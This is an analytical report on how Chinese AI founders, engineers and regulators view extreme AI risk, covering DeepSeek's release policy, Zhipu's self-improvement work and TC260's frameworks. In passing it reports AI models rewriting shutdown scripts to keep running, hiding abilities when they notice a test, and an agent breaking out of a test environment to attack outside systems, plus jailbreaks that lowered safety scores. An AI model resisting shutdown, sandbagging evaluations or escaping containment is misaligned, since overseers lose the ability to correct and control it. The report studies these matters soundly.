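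Soon afterwards DeepSeek suspended its second fundraising round, for which it had sought a valuation of about 480 billion yuan ($71 billion). *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, says Liang told prospective backers to hold off. He was frustrated that people had shared his candid remarks about China's dependence on Nvidia chips and its gap with the United States. His annoyance suggests that at least those parts of the transcript were real.

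If so, Liang had privately told investors in May much of what Xu told reporters in September, that China was behind, in large part because of computing power. Xu also drew a conclusion about danger. The leak is better evidence of why Liang stays quiet than of his views on danger. An ordinary remark about chips had disrupted a fundraising round worth billions, which would give him good reason to avoid speculating in public about extinction. Press reports of limits on foreign travel for some DeepSeek staff suggest that others at the company also have few chances to speak abroad.

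### An untrustworthy agent and an unhappy engineer

By the autumn Liang had co-authored a DeepSeek paper that came closer to the American worry. It warned that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an opinion column that quoted only that word and did not give the paper's title. The word could mean that agents deceive their users, or something much more routine, since engineers commonly treat any program they haven't checked as untrusted and run it in isolation. This is the nearest thing to a statement by Liang about loss of control, and the quotation is too short to show how worried he is.

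One of his engineers, Liu Shengyu, made a much longer statement. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a model's arithmetic run fast on a chip, and had just delivered an important one for DeepSeek's V4.1 model. Shortly after midnight on 14 September 2026, less than two days after Amodei's call to slow down, Liu posted an essay on a personal WeChat account. The essay's title means "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday", and 龙 reprinted the Chinese text in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*.

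Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months or a year. The better his kernels were, the faster the next model would train, and the sooner it would replace him. He kept working because he thought that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies' models would end his career anyway. He wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

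Liu also wrote that human beings have never hesitated to destroy themselves, but the futures he described were about who would own AI, not about extinction. In the good one, AI makes everyone much richer, while in the bad one a few companies keep the best systems for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with feeble ones. He did not trust OpenAI to prevent the bad future, and he trusted Anthropic even less. The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reported that he compared Anthropic controlling AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was exaggerating a little.

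The post passed 100,000 views within two days. On 15 September Liu added that these were personal opinions and that he had wanted to say goodbye to writing kernels by hand, not to write about how unlikeable Anthropic is. 字母榜's *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* nevertheless describes the essay as attacking the American proposal on the grounds that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for anyone behind. That wording is the columnist's, but it fits Liu's argument well enough.

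Liu's remedy was to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. That would help against a monopoly, but it would do nothing to stop an agent from escaping control, and it would make misuse easier, as Liang and colleagues had acknowledged in *Nature*. Liu's personal post does not commit DeepSeek to anything, but it shows that at least one engineer building its models, much like the people calling for a slowdown, thought the race was harmful and did not believe he could leave it.

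### An outside test

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and the American developer xAI. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. A company that publishes little about safety will do badly in its index, whatever the company does in private.

DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to examine the August version of its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two had agreed the fee in advance. This was a large change from a year earlier, when DeepSeek had kept its own evaluation secret.

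Concordia AI found the model less capable of harm than the best closed and open models in all five areas it tested. The model could help people find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory work easier for people with bad intentions. Its ability to copy or improve itself was limited. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia AI advised caution about that result because the model often identified the situation as a test.

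Guardrails are filters that a company runs on its servers around a model. They also made a large difference to misuse. Attacks designed to get round the model's refusals lowered its safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails restored between 18 and 47 of those points. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters. The model DeepSeek had given away was noticeably less safe than the one on its website, and its new policy is largely about that difference.

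### The policy of 3 December 2026

The policy is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's internal rules. DeepSeek opens it by writing that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic consequences, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reported in Chinese. The company names four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception), and loss of control.

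For loss of control, DeepSeek used the word *shikong* (失控), "out of control", which has none of the ambiguity of *anquan*. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek defines the term in the usual way, much as Amodei might, with examples that include self-replication, self-improvement, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists nearly the same four areas and also calls them systemic risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek referred to a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its red lines, the levels of risk that must not be crossed. DeepSeek may therefore have written the policy partly with European and Chinese regulators in mind. If so, the rules would be just as useful, but weaker evidence of what Liang himself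 fears.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) sets out three questions that DeepSeek uses to test a model in each area: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available to its users can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. DeepSeek asks the second question because a model that can deceive people and tends to do so is a different case from one that can but doesn't. The answer to the third depends on how people get the model, so DeepSeek approves its online service and its open weights separately. Before it publishes any weights, it repeats the tests with the server filters off.

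DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models. This gives the model a level in each area:

- L1: weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can put the model online and publish its weights after the usual safety assessment.
- L2: at least as strong as the best open model, but behind the closed leaders. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek has to analyse how close the model comes to a red line, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after a download), and consider releasing the model in stages. Its ethics committee also has to approve.
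- L3: level with the closed leaders or ahead of them. DeepSeek keeps the weights closed unless its analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and it puts that finding on record internally.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

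### One invented model

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron and scores its capacity for harm from 0 to 100. The model and the scores are invented, and the policy sets no such numbers.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 60 | 65 | L1 |
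| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) noted that DeepSeek grades each area separately and ignores the overall ranking. Because the weights are a single package, one L2 grade brings in the stricter conditions for all of Heron, even though its mean score is an unremarkable 44.25, against 52.5 for the open model.

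DeepSeek might approve Heron for its website first, with filters that block requests for help with hacking. It would then test Heron again without the filters, because they run on DeepSeek's servers and wouldn't be included with published weights. If Heron then helped the testers break into a company network, DeepSeek could train it to refuse such requests, although users can train refusals away, or try to remove the hacking skill itself. The committee would then decide whether to publish the weights. If Heron had scored 82 on cyberattacks, it would be at L3, and DeepSeek would not publish the weights unless it could show the safety margin.

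Now suppose the committee rejects Heron, and a month later another company publishes an open model that scores 65 on cyberattacks. Heron has not changed, but it is now weaker than the strongest open model in every area, so it drops to L1 and DeepSeek can publish it under the ordinary procedure.

The argument for this is reasonable. Criminals who can already download a better hacking tool gain little from a worse one, while Heron would help people who defend networks and want to run a model on their own machines. But under this approach, the least careful developer in the world sets the point at which DeepSeek's stricter conditions begin. If several companies reason the same way, one reckless release makes the next few easier to justify. DeepSeek does promise to record both how much each release adds to the total risk and how much it adds to what is already available, so the company could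 catch this problem if someone there acts on the record.

The argument applies better to misuse than to loss of control. A criminal needs only one good tool, so a second matters less. But a second model that resists shutdown is another system for people to keep under control, whatever the first one is doing.

The levels may require little for now, as DeepSeek's own V4 Pro shows. Concordia AI placed it below the best open models in every area, so it would probably be at L1 throughout, despite what it did to the shutdown scripts. That result mainly reflects what a model is inclined to do, while the levels are based on comparing what models can do. DeepSeek would have to catch such inclinations in its ordinary safety assessment, but the second question in that assessment is hard to answer about a model that can often tell when it is being tested.

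### What DeepSeek still decides for itself

Most of the policy's decisive terms depend on DeepSeek's own judgement. The company chooses the tests and decides when a risk is unacceptable. ChinaTechNews pointed out that DeepSeek relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. If only DeepSeek can see that margin, it is a weak protection because outsiders cannot check it.

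The committee's independence is limited in a similar way. The product team has seats on the committee, and its regular members all work for a company that Liang controls. DeepSeek does keep the teams that run safety tests separate from those that manage releases, which makes it harder for a product manager to influence a result. But 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubted whether companies would keep voluntary promises like these once safety conflicted with commercial interests.

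DeepSeek built its reputation by giving its models away, so the conflict is easy to foresee. If it ever caught up with the leading American companies, its rules would by default stop it from releasing the weights of its best model, just when releasing them would attract the most attention. That would also disappoint Liu, who wanted the most advanced AI to be open to everyone. DeepSeek could still offer the model cheaply online, but users would then depend on a company that could cut them off, which is what Liu feared from Anthropic.

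DeepSeek promised to release each new model with a model card, a public description confirming that the company has assessed the model under the policy. The card has to name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. Outsiders will be able to check whether the next card includes these things, but they will still have to trust DeepSeek's account of how close the model came to a red line.

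The levels also apply only to releases. They set no point at which DeepSeek would stop training a model or stop its own engineers from using one. By contrast, according to 刘, OpenAI said in November that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The gap in DeepSeek's policy matters most for loss of control, because a system can escape before anyone decides to release it. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, as Thorbecke described it, the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment. DeepSeek also relies on tests to assign a model its level, so a model could escape during testing before it had a level.

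## What do the founders of Zhipu, Moonshot and other Chinese start-ups say about extreme risk?

DeepSeek's policy commits the company but reveals little about Liang Wenfeng's own fears. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has been more open, telling his staff in July 2026 that the road to superintelligence was irreversible and that research on controlling it had to keep pace. Other founders of Chinese model companies have talked mostly about how to build AGI and who will benefit from it.

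### The AGI-Next meeting

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next meeting in Beijing. The speakers included Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. They spoke in Chinese, and a popular technology account published a transcript. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of it into English.

By a rough word count, three-quarters of the translation covers what models can do, how to improve them and how to sell them. About a fifth covers whether China can overtake the United States. Only around 4 percent covers danger, and nearly all of that comes from Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who gave the closing talk. The translators' cuts may have changed these proportions, especially because they summarised Yang's talk in a few paragraphs.

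Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20 percent, which he called very optimistic. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought the chance was quite high. Tang said the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because Chinese developers were comparing themselves with open models while the best American ones were closed. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that an analyst suspected the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

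Tang said the competition was pulling away two days after his company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, when few new shareholders would want to hear it. Lobbying might explain some of his gloom, but he was evidently willing to say unwelcome things in public, so general caution is a poor explanation for how little he said about danger.

Some of what Tang described that day would worry other people, but he presented all of it as a research programme. He said computers could store far more than humans, search faster, and produce logic too complex for humans to handle, and that together these abilities might amount to superintelligence. He also thought that machines might become self-aware, and that this was worth exploring. He did not address the problem that people cannot easily check logic they cannot handle.

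Yang's one remark on risk came from a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's own model. In ChinaTalk's summary, giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and "we cannot allow fear to bring progress to a halt." This is an argument against abandoning AGI altogether, but a weaker one against developing it more slowly, as Amodei proposed eight months later. It also doesn't account for human extinction, which would lower that upper bound too.

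Zhang Bo said people want AI to do harder tasks but fear it "may surpass us and become a new kind of subject". He described three levels: AI that acts, AI that can bear responsibility, and AI that is conscious. He said the third "is what people fear most" and asked what humans should do once machines reach it. But he told people running companies that "we may not need to think that far ahead" and that they could concentrate on the first two levels.

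He did ask them to consider governance and alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want, though he had doubts. He said that humans are greedy and deceptive, so they are not obviously the right standard for a machine, and that governing researchers and users matters more than governing machines.

His scheme is flawed because an AI system can escape control without being conscious. The OpenAI agent that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 only had to be good at hacking and badly directed. It belongs at Zhang Bo's first level, which he said AI had already reached. A company that treats loss of control as a problem of machine consciousness can put off dealing with it for decades.

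### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Prospectuses for two Hong Kong listings scheduled for the same week provide a second kind of evidence. Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January, and MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, planned to follow on the 9th (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). In Hong Kong, directors can face criminal as well as civil liability for a misleading prospectus, including one with important omissions, while speakers at AGI-Next faced no such liability for their remarks.

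Zhipu told investors in its filing that the company began with the idea of pursuing AGI in China. MiniMax told investors it was aiming for AI that could perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, and planned to spend around 90 percent of the money it raised on research and development.

The harms MiniMax described in detail were more ordinary. It warned that courts could hold it and its users liable for what its products generate. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued it in California in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo AI copied their characters. This passage doesn't show whether MiniMax or Zhipu also warned investors about loss of control or help with weapons, since a prospectus can list many other dangers.

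The risk of terrorists misusing AI would carry more weight in such a document than the risk of human extinction. If a terrorist built a weapon with Zhipu's help, Zhipu would face lawsuits and bans that its competitors would not, so its shareholders have a particular reason to want a warning. Extinction threatens shareholders no more than anyone else, and no investor would be left to sue. A lawyer could reasonably leave it out even if the founder thought about it every day.

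### Tang Jie on superintelligence and self-improvement

Tang's longest statement on danger is a letter of 11 July 2026, which 36氪 published in Chinese as *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信：“GLM时刻”之后，什么是更重要的事* (2026). The letter was nominally internal, but Tang addressed it to Zhipu's staff and to "partners who care about the future of AI" (a literal translation), so he probably expected outsiders to read it.

He said AGI would have to equal the combined wisdom of all humanity and be able to create knowledge as original as the theory of relativity. On the way there, AI would have to carry out tasks lasting months or years, run as groups of independent agents, and train itself. After that, it would learn what "I" means, then touch on human emotion and eventually consciousness. He called the road from AGI to superintelligence irreversible.

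To support this, Tang cited a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*. In the scenario Tang described, no single model ever gets beyond human level, but the number of copies running grows tenfold every year and reaches 100 million after five years, which implies a starting point of about 1,000. The copies would think much faster than people and share everything they learned, so as a group they would be superintelligent.

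The calculation assumes that computing power will keep growing, which governments could in principle limit. It therefore supports the claim that superintelligence will come if nobody intervenes, which is weaker than the claim that its arrival is "irreversible". It also suggests a greater danger than Tang acknowledged, because 100 million copies of one model would share its faults as well as its knowledge.

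Zhipu's response is a two-year programme, which TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) calls Touch High in English. Three of its four parts are the abilities Tang had listed. The fourth is safety governance, which he said he most wanted to stress. He promised to build human ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values instead of adding safety patches afterwards. He also planned to spend on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision.

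In the letter, Tang used *anquan* both for this work and for China's national security. But he also wrote that achieving superintelligence and researching *chaoji duiqi* (超级对齐) must advance together. That term means "superalignment", keeping superintelligence in line with human goals, and does not have the same ambiguity. This is a clear statement by a serving Chinese founder that superintelligence needs to be controlled. Tang did not say what Zhipu would do if either fell behind. He ended the letter by declaring that not reaching the summit is failure, which suggests he would be reluctant to wait.

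Tang also argued that openness makes AI safer, because real safety comes from many people building, sharing and supervising the technology. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted that the timing was awkward because Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described a more specific argument for openness, that cybersecurity teams can inspect open models, modify them and use them for defence. This is a good argument that openness helps people find flaws, but it doesn't explain how to fix them in copies that people have already downloaded.

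On 17 September, Tang announced that Zhipu had built the smallest possible loop of recursive self-improvement. Agents running on a Zhipu model had spent two weeks speeding up the software that serves the company's models across more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and had roughly tripled its output. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), he said full self-improvement was still far off, and people still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change.

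Tang says the agents got stuck at first because their only information was that the system had slowed down, not where or why. The loop worked once his team gave them small tests that were easy to run and had objective answers, such as whether a calculation was correct and where the time was going. One agent then found a program doing the same calculation four times and made it 1.71 times as fast.

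No comparably easy and objective test exists for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. If self-improvement works best where checking is easy, it will probably raise capability faster than safety, and one of Tang's two lines of research will get ahead of the other unless someone deliberately holds it back. Zhipu's funding plans also favor self-improvement. 凤凰网 reported that the company had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and meant to put 60 percent, about 20 billion, into recursive self-improvement, perhaps twice the sum Tang had mentioned for interpretability.

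On 2 November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang considered self-improvement both a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. A few weeks later, a blog post on Chinese views of AI, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), gave the impression that Chinese companies had come to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That may be true of many of them, but Tang and Eddie Wu of Alibaba are exceptions.

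### Zhang Peng, Yang Zhilin, Yan Junjie and Kai-Fu Lee

Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, has sounded less excited than Tang. When Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model at the end of September 2025, he told reporters that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would remain behind in many others, a forecast that did not address danger.

Yang Zhilin had described his outlook more fully in August 2025, a few months before AGI-Next, in a Chinese-language podcast with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun. He drew on *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which the physicist David Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but that people can solve them by creating new knowledge. This fits Yang's later remark about fear. Someone who worries about extinction can accept Deutsch's argument and still object that people need to survive a problem to learn from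 it.

Like Liang and his engineer Liu Shengyu, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, addressed the fear of monopoly rather than the fear of losing control of AI. Speaking in Chinese at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, he said that AGI would certainly arrive and would serve everyone, and that no single company would control it. One reason he gave was that companies align their models with different goals, so the models turn out differently. By alignment he meant something close to a product's character.

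Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, founded the model company 01.AI in 2023. It stopped training the largest models in early 2025. Lee has written about mass death from autonomous weapons rather than from runaway AI. In his English-language book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he played down superintelligence and predicted a crisis of lost jobs and inequality. In *The Atlantic* in September 2021, he called autonomous weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. He argued that nuclear deterrence would not carry over to them, because a country might be unable to trace a surprise attack and punish the attacker.

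### Two people who left

Zhang Hongjiang was chief executive of the software company Kingsoft and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Tang led an early large-model project. He is now a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital. At a forum in Singapore in September 2026, he told Yicai Global that more effort should go into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into making them more capable. The article, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, was published in English on 29 September with no translator credited.

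Zhang Hongjiang was talking about loss of control, although the headline uses the word "security". His example was the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face. He was worried because nobody had designed it to do harm and it could plan its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved". Xu had said twelve days earlier that people in China feel such risks less, but Zhang Hongjiang felt them from reading about an American model.

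He compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes to safety. He thought AI would be harder to supervise, partly because it is software, whereas nuclear tests leave traces that satellites and seismic stations can detect. He also said that a few state institutions carry out most nuclear tests, while companies all over the world build AI for profit. He concluded that self-restraint would not be enough and that countries needed to supervise AI together. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said.

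His comparison explains why an agreement is needed better than it explains how one would work. If outsiders can't see what a company is training, they can't easily tell whether it is keeping its promises. Checking may be slightly easier than he suggested, because training a large model takes a data centre that is hard to hide, though satellite images can't show what is running inside.

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019 and then set up an AI institute at Tsinghua. He has signed several international warnings about AI. By 2024 he was proposing that developers of the most advanced models spend a tenth of their budgets on studying the risks, and that every AI agent have a person or company legally responsible for it. He also expected AGI to take another 15 to 20 years. Robin Li, his former boss at Baidu, made a similar forecast but sounded much less worried about the risks,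 so their forecasts don't explain the difference in tone.

### Does leaving make people franker?

Investors and professors can probably speak more plainly about risk than serving founders, because they have no model to sell, no staff to reassure and fewer officials to please. Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin called more plainly for restraint or for spending on safety than most of the founders still in charge. Serving founders also have to think about the share price. 第一财经 reported that shares in the two Hong Kong-listed model companies fell sharply on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, and linked the falls to new fundraising and the American talk of slowing down.

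But seven people is a very small sample. Suppose we count three of them, Tang and the two who left, as frank about extreme risk. If frankness had nothing to do with leaving, the chance that both leavers would be frank is 3/7 × 2/6, or one in seven. If we also count Kai-Fu Lee as frank, for his warning about weapons, the chance rises to two in seven. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a link, because the two leavers are well known for their warnings. Jack Ma also left, and he did not become a prominent voice on loss of control.

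It would be better to compare what one person said before and after changing jobs. Lee is the closest example. He gave his most serious warning as an investor, before he ran a model company. That fits the theory, but he also had a book to promote at the time.

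## How closely do Chinese executives follow the government's language on AI safety?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, a Chinese government standards committee warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control. Three days later, Eric Xu of Huawei said people in China feel AI's risks less than Americans do. In this case, the committee sounded more worried than Xu did.

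### What the government has written

The committee, TC260, writes China's cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expected China to turn it into standards and rules quickly. They noted that TC260 had drafted a plan for those standards within four months of the framework's first version.

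The TC260 committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) called for "equal emphasis on development and security" and, in the next line, for giving priority to innovation. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps both ideas and makes promoting innovation the "first task" (a literal translation). The two are hard to reconcile, because giving priority to innovation puts development ahead of security. Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave development more weight in rhetoric and in practice. The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as "security" in the 2024 quotation and as "safety" in the title.

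TC260's wording on loss of control became more definite with each version.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control | Where it put the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans" | Last in the list of risks |
| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | AI might do all this after sudden "leaps" in intelligence that nobody expected | In the list of risks, with a new governing principle of preventing loss of control |
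| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend", and its speed and direction might exceed human control | In the preface, with reported cases later in the text |

The official English text of the first version misleadingly says there "is a risk" of these things. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gave the meaning as "could not be ruled out". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) translated the 2025 passage with a similar hedge. A reader who compared only the English texts might think TC260 had become less certain in 2025.

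In the second version, TC260 also called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. It graded risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the aims included humanity's long-term survival.

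By its third version, TC260's framework was describing incidents that had already happened. Citing industry reports, the committee wrote that some models had altered shutdown scripts to keep running, and that others had hidden their abilities once they noticed a test. It also described models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. The committee called for research on common rules for AI's "catastrophic risks" (literally *zainanxing fengxian*). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that companies, as well as state institutes, helped to draft the framework.

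### What Xi added

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". The quotations are from the official English text, which names no translator.

China's AI ethics norms of September 2021 already included the second of those phrases, but loss of control, *shikong*, was new. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of the danger for AI specifically. She added that it was still unclear whether China's leaders worry about a model's goals going wrong the way AI safety researchers do.

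Chinese diplomats had used similar language earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. The institute campaigns for international limits on AI and was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection cannot show how typical they are.

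The first sentence of TC260's 2026 preface repeats 63 consecutive characters from the Chinese text of Xi's speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). None of the executives' statements about AI safety in the earlier chapters shows this kind of direct copying.

### Who called the American warnings fearmongering?

Thorbecke wrote, without naming an official, that Beijing had dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper *Global Times* used the same word in an English headline on 14 September, but to complain about fear of China, not of AI. According to a headline in *The Straits Times*, *Global Times* also called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

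The day before, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. So Chinese officials can consider AI dangerous and still reject the American proposal. Executives are close to the official position when they criticise Amodei's plan, but not when they say that AI cannot escape human control.

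### Who used the phrases first?

The table compares four official phrases with the closest remarks by executives. The dates are for prominent early uses, so finding an older speech could change the order.

| Official phrase | Official use | Executives' use | Who was earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and controllable (*anquan kekong*) | July 2017, AI development plan ("safe, reliable and controllable"); June 2019, AI principles; July 2026, Xi | May 2018, Robin Li; September 2018, Pony Ma ("controllable" and "reliable") | The state, though Li preceded the 2019 principles |
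| Equal weight for development and security | July 2023, rules on generative AI; September 2024 and 2026, TC260 | Spring 2023, Zhou Hongyi (not developing is the greatest insecurity); September 2026, Xu (both development and risk control) | Zhou, by a few months, for AI |
| Technology for good (*xiangshan*) | March 2022, science ethics guidelines; October 2023, global AI initiative; September 2024, TC260 | March 2019, Pony Ma; September 2026, Xu | Tencent |
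| Preventing loss of control (*shikong*) | September 2025, TC260; July 2026, Xi | 3 December 2026, DeepSeek's risk policy | The state |

Robin Li called "safe and controllable" the highest principle of AI ethics about a year before a government expert committee included it in its eight *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. Li took a phrase the government had already used about computer networks and applied it to AI ethics. China's national security law used it in 2015, and Xi asked for a "safe and controllable" system of information technology in October 2016.

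Tencent has a better claim to have been first. Pony Ma put forward *keji xiangshan* in March 2019, three years before the Communist Party's central office and the State Council used the phrase in their guidelines on science ethics. Officials may not have taken it from Tencent, though. *Xiangshan*, roughly "turning towards good", is an ordinary expression with positive moral connotations, and a government writer could have chosen it independently.

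It is also less clear than it looks who came first on giving development and security equal weight. Zhou made his remark about AI before the rules of July 2023, but Xi had said in April 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security is the condition for development. Zhou's remark could easily be inferred from the first half of that statement.

Chinese executives have closely echoed the government's warnings about loss of control less often than its other language on AI safety. Tang Jie's letter on superalignment, dated 11 July 2026, came six days before Xi's speech and used a technical term instead of the official *shikong* ("loss of control"). DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 used *shikong*, but its list of risks also closely matches the European code.

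### Zhou Hongyi and the greatest insecurity

Zhou founded 360, a Chinese security-software company, and is a member of the national political advisory body. In a Chinese-language speech at a digital-security forum on 29 March 2023, he predicted that AI would become conscious between GPT-6 and GPT-8. He said it might then upgrade itself, and people would face security problems they could not foresee. TC260 first warned about self-aware AI eighteen months later.

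That spring Zhou also said that failing to develop AI is the greatest insecurity (*bu fazhan shi zui da de bu anquan*). *Anquan* can mean either security or safety. The claim is reasonable if it means national security, since a country without advanced AI may be unable to stop attacks by people who have it. Chen Yixin's warning about American models supports this reading. The claim is much weaker if *anquan* means safety from accidents, because a company cannot lose control of a system it never built, though someone else's system could still harm it. A listener worried about accidents may therefore think Zhou has addressed a different concern.

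His later remarks were mostly about security in the first sense. In a Beijing interview reported by China Daily (2024), Zhou pointed to the weaknesses of large models themselves and to criminals' use of AI to write attack software and build phishing sites. In Tianjin on 29 May 2025, he gave examples of agents' mistakes, such as wrongly sending an important email or stopping a production line. According to Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出“以模制模”应对AI安全挑战* (2025), he proposed using models to control models while leaving enough room for innovation.

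A security model could check an agent's actions far faster than a person, but it could have the same blind spots as the model it is checking, or an attacker could deceive both. Zhou's idea would therefore work best for the common faults he described and least well for a very capable system trying to avoid detection.

Zhou has taken similar ideas to the government. In March 2024, as a member of the advisory body, he planned to propose that the state regulate AI security, because he thought the technology would eventually affect every part of society. In a China Daily interview that 360 reposted on its forum, he said that security problems with AI's technology, content and ethics posed significant dangers. A year later, after DeepSeek had become popular, he told the state broadcaster CGTN in English that he had suggested the country use a security model to prevent potential risks (CEOInterviews,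 *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*).

360 had already trained such a model, after spending 30 billion yuan on technology over ten years. If the government had followed the 2025 suggestion, 360 would have been an obvious supplier. Zhou may well believe the product is necessary, since people who sell protection against a threat are often sincerely worried about it. But his proposals don't show how he would weigh safety against profit, because both give him a reason to make them.

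### Liu Qingfeng and the other delegates

Liu Qingfeng chairs iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition, and is a deputy in the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Deputies and members of the advisory body can send proposals to the government at the annual meetings in March, and departments must reply to these proposals but are not required to agree with them.

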